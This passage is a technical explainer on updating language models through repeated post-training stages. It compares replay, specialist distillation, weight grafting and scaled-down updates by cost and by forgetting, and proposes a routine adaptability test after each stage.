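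Replaying a small share of earlier data isn't always enough. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model 3,000 facts in six stages of 500. The model recalled 31.0% of the facts with replay, compared with 12.6% without it and 61.2% when it learned them all at once.

In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) tested a form of replay that needs old prompts but no old answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned in turn from five specialist models, one each for logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. In each later stage, it also answered some prompts from earlier subjects, and a frozen copy of the model from the end of the previous stage was the teacher for those answers.

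Without replay, the final model scored 6.2 points lower on average than one trained on all five subjects together. One replay step for every three new steps recovered 3.8 of those points. But these replay steps were split among the earlier subjects, and safety, which came fourth, received only one. Giving every earlier subject seven replay steps in each later stage recovered 5.8 points.

The more generous schedule added 70 replay steps to 104 steps of new training, and this overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of stages. At the same proportions, six equal updates would take 11 units of training, the same as restarting once at the end. The schedule also lowered the score on the newest subject, so a developer who uses a lot of replay might mistake its effect for a loss of plasticity.

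Developers can still use replay if the old data are gone. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model generated its own examples of earlier tasks before it learned each new one, and this completely prevented forgetting. The model had only 2 million parameters and the tasks were simple, such as adding and sorting numbers. A large model's own examples would also reproduce any faults it already had.

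### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

On-policy distillation, the most successful method in Ma and colleagues' comparison, trains a student on its own answers with guidance from a teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In its simplest form, each token then gets an advantage:

advantage = log(probability under the teacher) − log(probability under the student)

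If the student gave a token a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 3%, the advantage is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it provides much less information about which parts of the answer were good.

To add a requirement this way, a developer trains a new specialist from the same SFT checkpoint as the others, tests it separately, and then distills all the specialists into a fresh copy of that checkpoint. A failed run affects only one specialist, and the developer can correct an alignment fault in one without retraining the rest.

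Distillation also takes fairly little training. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student came close to the instruction-following and software specialists after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per subject, compared with 150,000 or more for training each specialist. If distillation takes a sixth of a unit per specialist and the developer repeats it at every release from the second onwards, six updates take about 9.3 units. That estimate leaves out the teachers' computation and the storage for all the specialists.

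The specialists also need to be similar to the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model, the student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5 to 45.6, about where it had been before distillation. With another version of the distillation loss, the score fell below 1. Specialists trained from an old base model may therefore be poor teachers after a developer moves to a new one.

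Several developers now distill specialist models into a single model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek's previous pipeline with distillation from more than ten specialists. DeepSeek's stated reason is that mixed reinforcement learning and weight merging often make performance worse. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, which are loaded one at a time because they don't all fit in GPU memory at once. The developers chose on-policy distillation over SFT on the specialists' answers because SFT gives the student no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes.

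The route also works for small models. *IronLLM* (2026) uses it for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and reuses the same specialists for a lighter version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training only two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. That division suits a developer who expects to revise the alignment training more often than the rest.

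Merging the specialists' weights can take even less compute. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a simple merge of four image-and-text specialists, with no further training, scored as well as a model distilled from the usual starting point for 200 updates. But a merged model can have good average scores and still be unsafe. When Qiu merged each specialist as it became available, the final model responded safely to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests.

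### Distillation between stages in Nemotron-Cascade 2

A developer who keeps adding stages can use distillation to repair the model along the way. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released in March 2026. After SFT, the model went through reinforcement learning, first for instruction following and then for a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output. Distillation came next, followed by RLHF and separate stages for long documents, programming and software repair.

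The first Nemotron-Cascade put RLHF before instruction-following training. Yang and colleagues reversed the order because instruction-following training lowered chat quality, while their new form of RLHF barely affected instruction following. They could therefore train for strict instruction following first and then use RLHF to restore chat quality. But when they included answers without written reasoning in RLHF, instruction following dropped too far for the model to recover fully. They conclude that the best order depends on the model and its data, so a developer can't simply copy another pipeline's order.

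Even with a good order, some scores fell. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks often shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics. The distillation stage used three teachers from the model's own training. The mathematics teacher was the original SFT checkpoint, the chat teacher was that checkpoint after RLHF, and the third teacher was the model at the end of the two reinforcement learning stages.

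Distillation usually converged within 40 to 50 steps. In a test with only mathematics prompts, it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 in 30 steps, recovering the teacher's level, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25 steps. On difficult chat prompts, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF reached 80.7 after 160. The chat comparison somewhat overstates distillation's advantage, because the chat teacher had itself required RLHF.

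*GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar repair at the end of the pipeline. Its developers found that optimising for one goal after another could gradually degrade earlier skills, so the last stage distills from the final checkpoints of the preceding stages. In Qiu's experiment, a final repair of this kind recovered 5.9 of the 6.2 points lost in sequential training, about as much as the generous replay schedule. This repair requires a saved checkpoint from every preceding stage, while Qiu's replay needs only the most recent one.

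These repairs restore old skills but don't necessarily make new ones easier to learn. They also bring back the teacher's behavior on the chosen prompts, so a developer shouldn't use a checkpoint from before a safety correction as the teacher for prompts where the correction was meant to change the model's response.

A simpler option is to run fewer stages in sequence. Ettinger and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 when they started its conversational branch from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint instead of its final one.

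### Moving tuning to a new base model

Grafting six new requirements onto the tuned model takes 6 units. It usually does less harm than direct training, as in the Shadow-FT experiments, but each update may have a weaker effect.

Grafts can also carry tuning from one model version to the next. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model without any training:

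new model = Llama 3.1 base + (Llama 3.0 Instruct − Llama 3.0 base)

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base with 3.0 tuning | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
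| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |

The graft turned a base model into one that followed instructions better than Meta's own tuned version, but on the other tests in the table the grafted model scored within 1.3 points of the old Llama 3.0 Instruct. It therefore preserved the old tuning well but gained little from the newer base model or Meta's improved post-training. None of these tests measures refusals, so a developer would have to check separately whether safety training transferred too.

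Lin and colleagues also trained the older tuned model on individual languages and transferred each resulting update to the newer one, Llama 3.1 Instruct. The Turkish update raised the newer model's score on a knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2. The Sinhala update lowered its score from 33.0 to 32.3, because the newer model was already better at Sinhala than the older one was after its Sinhala training.

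Updates transfer best between similar checkpoints. In an experiment with OLMo 2, a mathematics update learned halfway through mid-training raised the final base model's GSM8K score from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly above the score from training that model directly. An update learned early in pretraining lowered the score to 19.6.

Even that bad graft was a useful starting point. After the usual fine-tuning, it reached 78.6, while the base model reached 75.5 with the same fine-tuning. Grafted models also generally learned faster. Part of the advantage may come from extra training, since the researchers had used the same mathematics data to produce the update. Still, earlier tuning on a task evidently doesn't have to make later tuning on that task less effective.

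### Scaling tuning down

A developer can also weaken post-training without removing it. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, tested this method, called partial adaptation, on 18 open models:

new weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)

The mixing weight λ ranged from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the fully tuned model). On 21 language tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt, all 18 models did best at a λ below 1, often around 0.5 or 0.6. For 17 of them, the best mixture beat both the base and tuned versions. The gains were small, at most 2.5 points. But at the λ that was best for the language tasks, the models' win rate on AlpacaEval fell by between 1 and 17 points.

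Partial adaptation scales down the changes made by fine-tuning. It takes almost no compute, but it weakens the useful effects of tuning along with the harmful ones, and if a developer has added several alignment stages, it weakens all of them at once. İrsoy and colleagues didn't measure safety or train the scaled-down models further, so their results don't show whether scaling down makes a model easier to adapt.

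Scaling down only the latest update is less drastic. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this after teaching Qwen2.5-7B mathematics with orthogonal fine-tuning, which mostly rotates the existing weights.

| Strength of the update | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (before training) | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| 40% | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| 80% | 46.9 | 44.8 |
| 100% | 46.9 | 44.4 |

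With the update at 40% strength, the model was better at mathematics than at full strength and had lost no general ability, so the training had gone further than it needed to. The best strength varied between settings, so a developer has to test several values on held-out data. A safety update also needs separate safety tests at each strength, since the weakened version might refuse less reliably even if its general scores improve.

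The table compares the costs of the main routes for six equal updates.

| Route | Units of training | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Continue each time | 6 | Latest checkpoint |
| Learn each update on the base model and graft it | 6 | Base model and latest checkpoint |
| Train specialists and distill them at every release | About 9.3 | SFT checkpoint and all specialists |
| Continue with a generous amount of replay | 11 | Latest checkpoint and old prompts |
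| Continue five times, then restart once | 11 | Base model and all data |
| Restart at every release | 21 | Base model and all data |

Continuing from the current model is a sensible default, with a modest amount of replay and a saved checkpoint after every stage. Developers have more reason to use specialist models if they have several teams working on different skills or expect to revise safety training often. Restarting at every release is hard to justify on present evidence, because distillation, grafting and replay can each prevent or repair much of the damage with less compute.

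### A routine test after each stage

None of these choices requires a developer to guess whether a model has become less adaptable. After each stage, the developer can run the same short test:

1. Copy the new checkpoint and record its scores on the test task and on a fixed set of unrelated tests.
2. Train the copy on the task for a fixed number of steps, trying at least three learning rates.
3. Record the score at regular intervals to measure learning speed, and the final score at the end.
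4. Repeat the unrelated tests, including refusals, factual beliefs and consistency of preferences.
5. Delete the copy and continue from the original checkpoint.

The test task must stay out of all other training. Invented facts about an invented company would work well, since they can't turn up in web data by accident. A second task should use reinforcement learning, which is hurt more than SFT when the model's outputs become less varied. A third could be a small alignment correction, such as teaching the model to answer one kind of harmless question it tends to refuse. This task most directly measures whether developers can still correct the model.

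Researchers already use parts of this design. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares different kinds of early training by running the same reinforcement learning from each resulting checkpoint and scoring the models on seven benchmarks. A developer would make the same comparison between checkpoints from successive stages of one model.

Developers need to measure a method's effect on general ability along with its final score. In the *PEFT-Arena* comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B raised its mathematics score by 15.3 points but lowered general ability by 12.7. Another method, VeRA, did not lower general ability but raised the mathematics score by only 4.1 points.

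The developer should compare each result with those of all earlier checkpoints, not only the previous one. A loss of 2 points per stage might look like noise each time but would add up to 12 points over six stages. Running the test twice on the same checkpoint with different random seeds shows how much results can differ by chance.

Between these tests, developers can use a check that takes less compute and runs during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) tracks how much worse the model predicts a sample of old text than it did before training, and adds replay when the loss rises. This check can miss damage to abilities that the sample doesn't cover, so it can't replace the full test.

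The full test needn't take much compute. If each short run uses 1% of the compute for one update, then running three tasks at three learning rates, with two seeds each, uses 18%. Over six updates, that adds up to about 1.1 updates' worth of compute, compared with 5 extra updates' worth for a single restart at the sixth.

### When to restart

Most bad results on the test call for something cheaper than a restart.

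| Test result | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| High starting score, small gain | Little left to gain | Use a harder test task |
| Good final score, more side damage | Overwriting | Graft the update, add replay or scale the update down |
| Learns from examples but not from reinforcement learning | Too little variety in answers | Run SFT first or use an earlier SFT checkpoint |
| Old skills are worse, new learning is normal | Forgetting | Distill from an earlier checkpoint |
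| Lower final score at every learning rate | Possible loss of plasticity | Train for longer, then try to repair the checkpoint |

Only the last result is a reason to consider restarting, and only if the gap is larger than chance would produce and remains after longer training. Before restarting, the developer should try scaling down the latest update, averaging in some of the base model's weights, or resetting the few neurons most responsible for overconfidence. If the model still learns clearly less well than an earlier checkpoint after these changes, further stages will probably cost more and achieve less.

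An alignment fault can also justify a restart if it returns after each later update even though the model learned a correction. The developer can use the saved checkpoints to find the stage where the fault first appeared, then restart from just before that stage without the data that caused it. A restart is also reasonable if side damage keeps growing despite replay and grafting, or if grafts are too weak to teach the requirement.

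Developers rarely need to go back to the base model. If they discover a fault after the sixth update but the checkpoint after the third still passes the test, they can start from that checkpoint and repeat three updates instead of six.

Before a full restart, the developer should run the same test on the base model. If it learns the task no better than the tuned model does, repeating post-training won't help. The developer would need a different base model, perhaps one pretrained with stronger weight decay.
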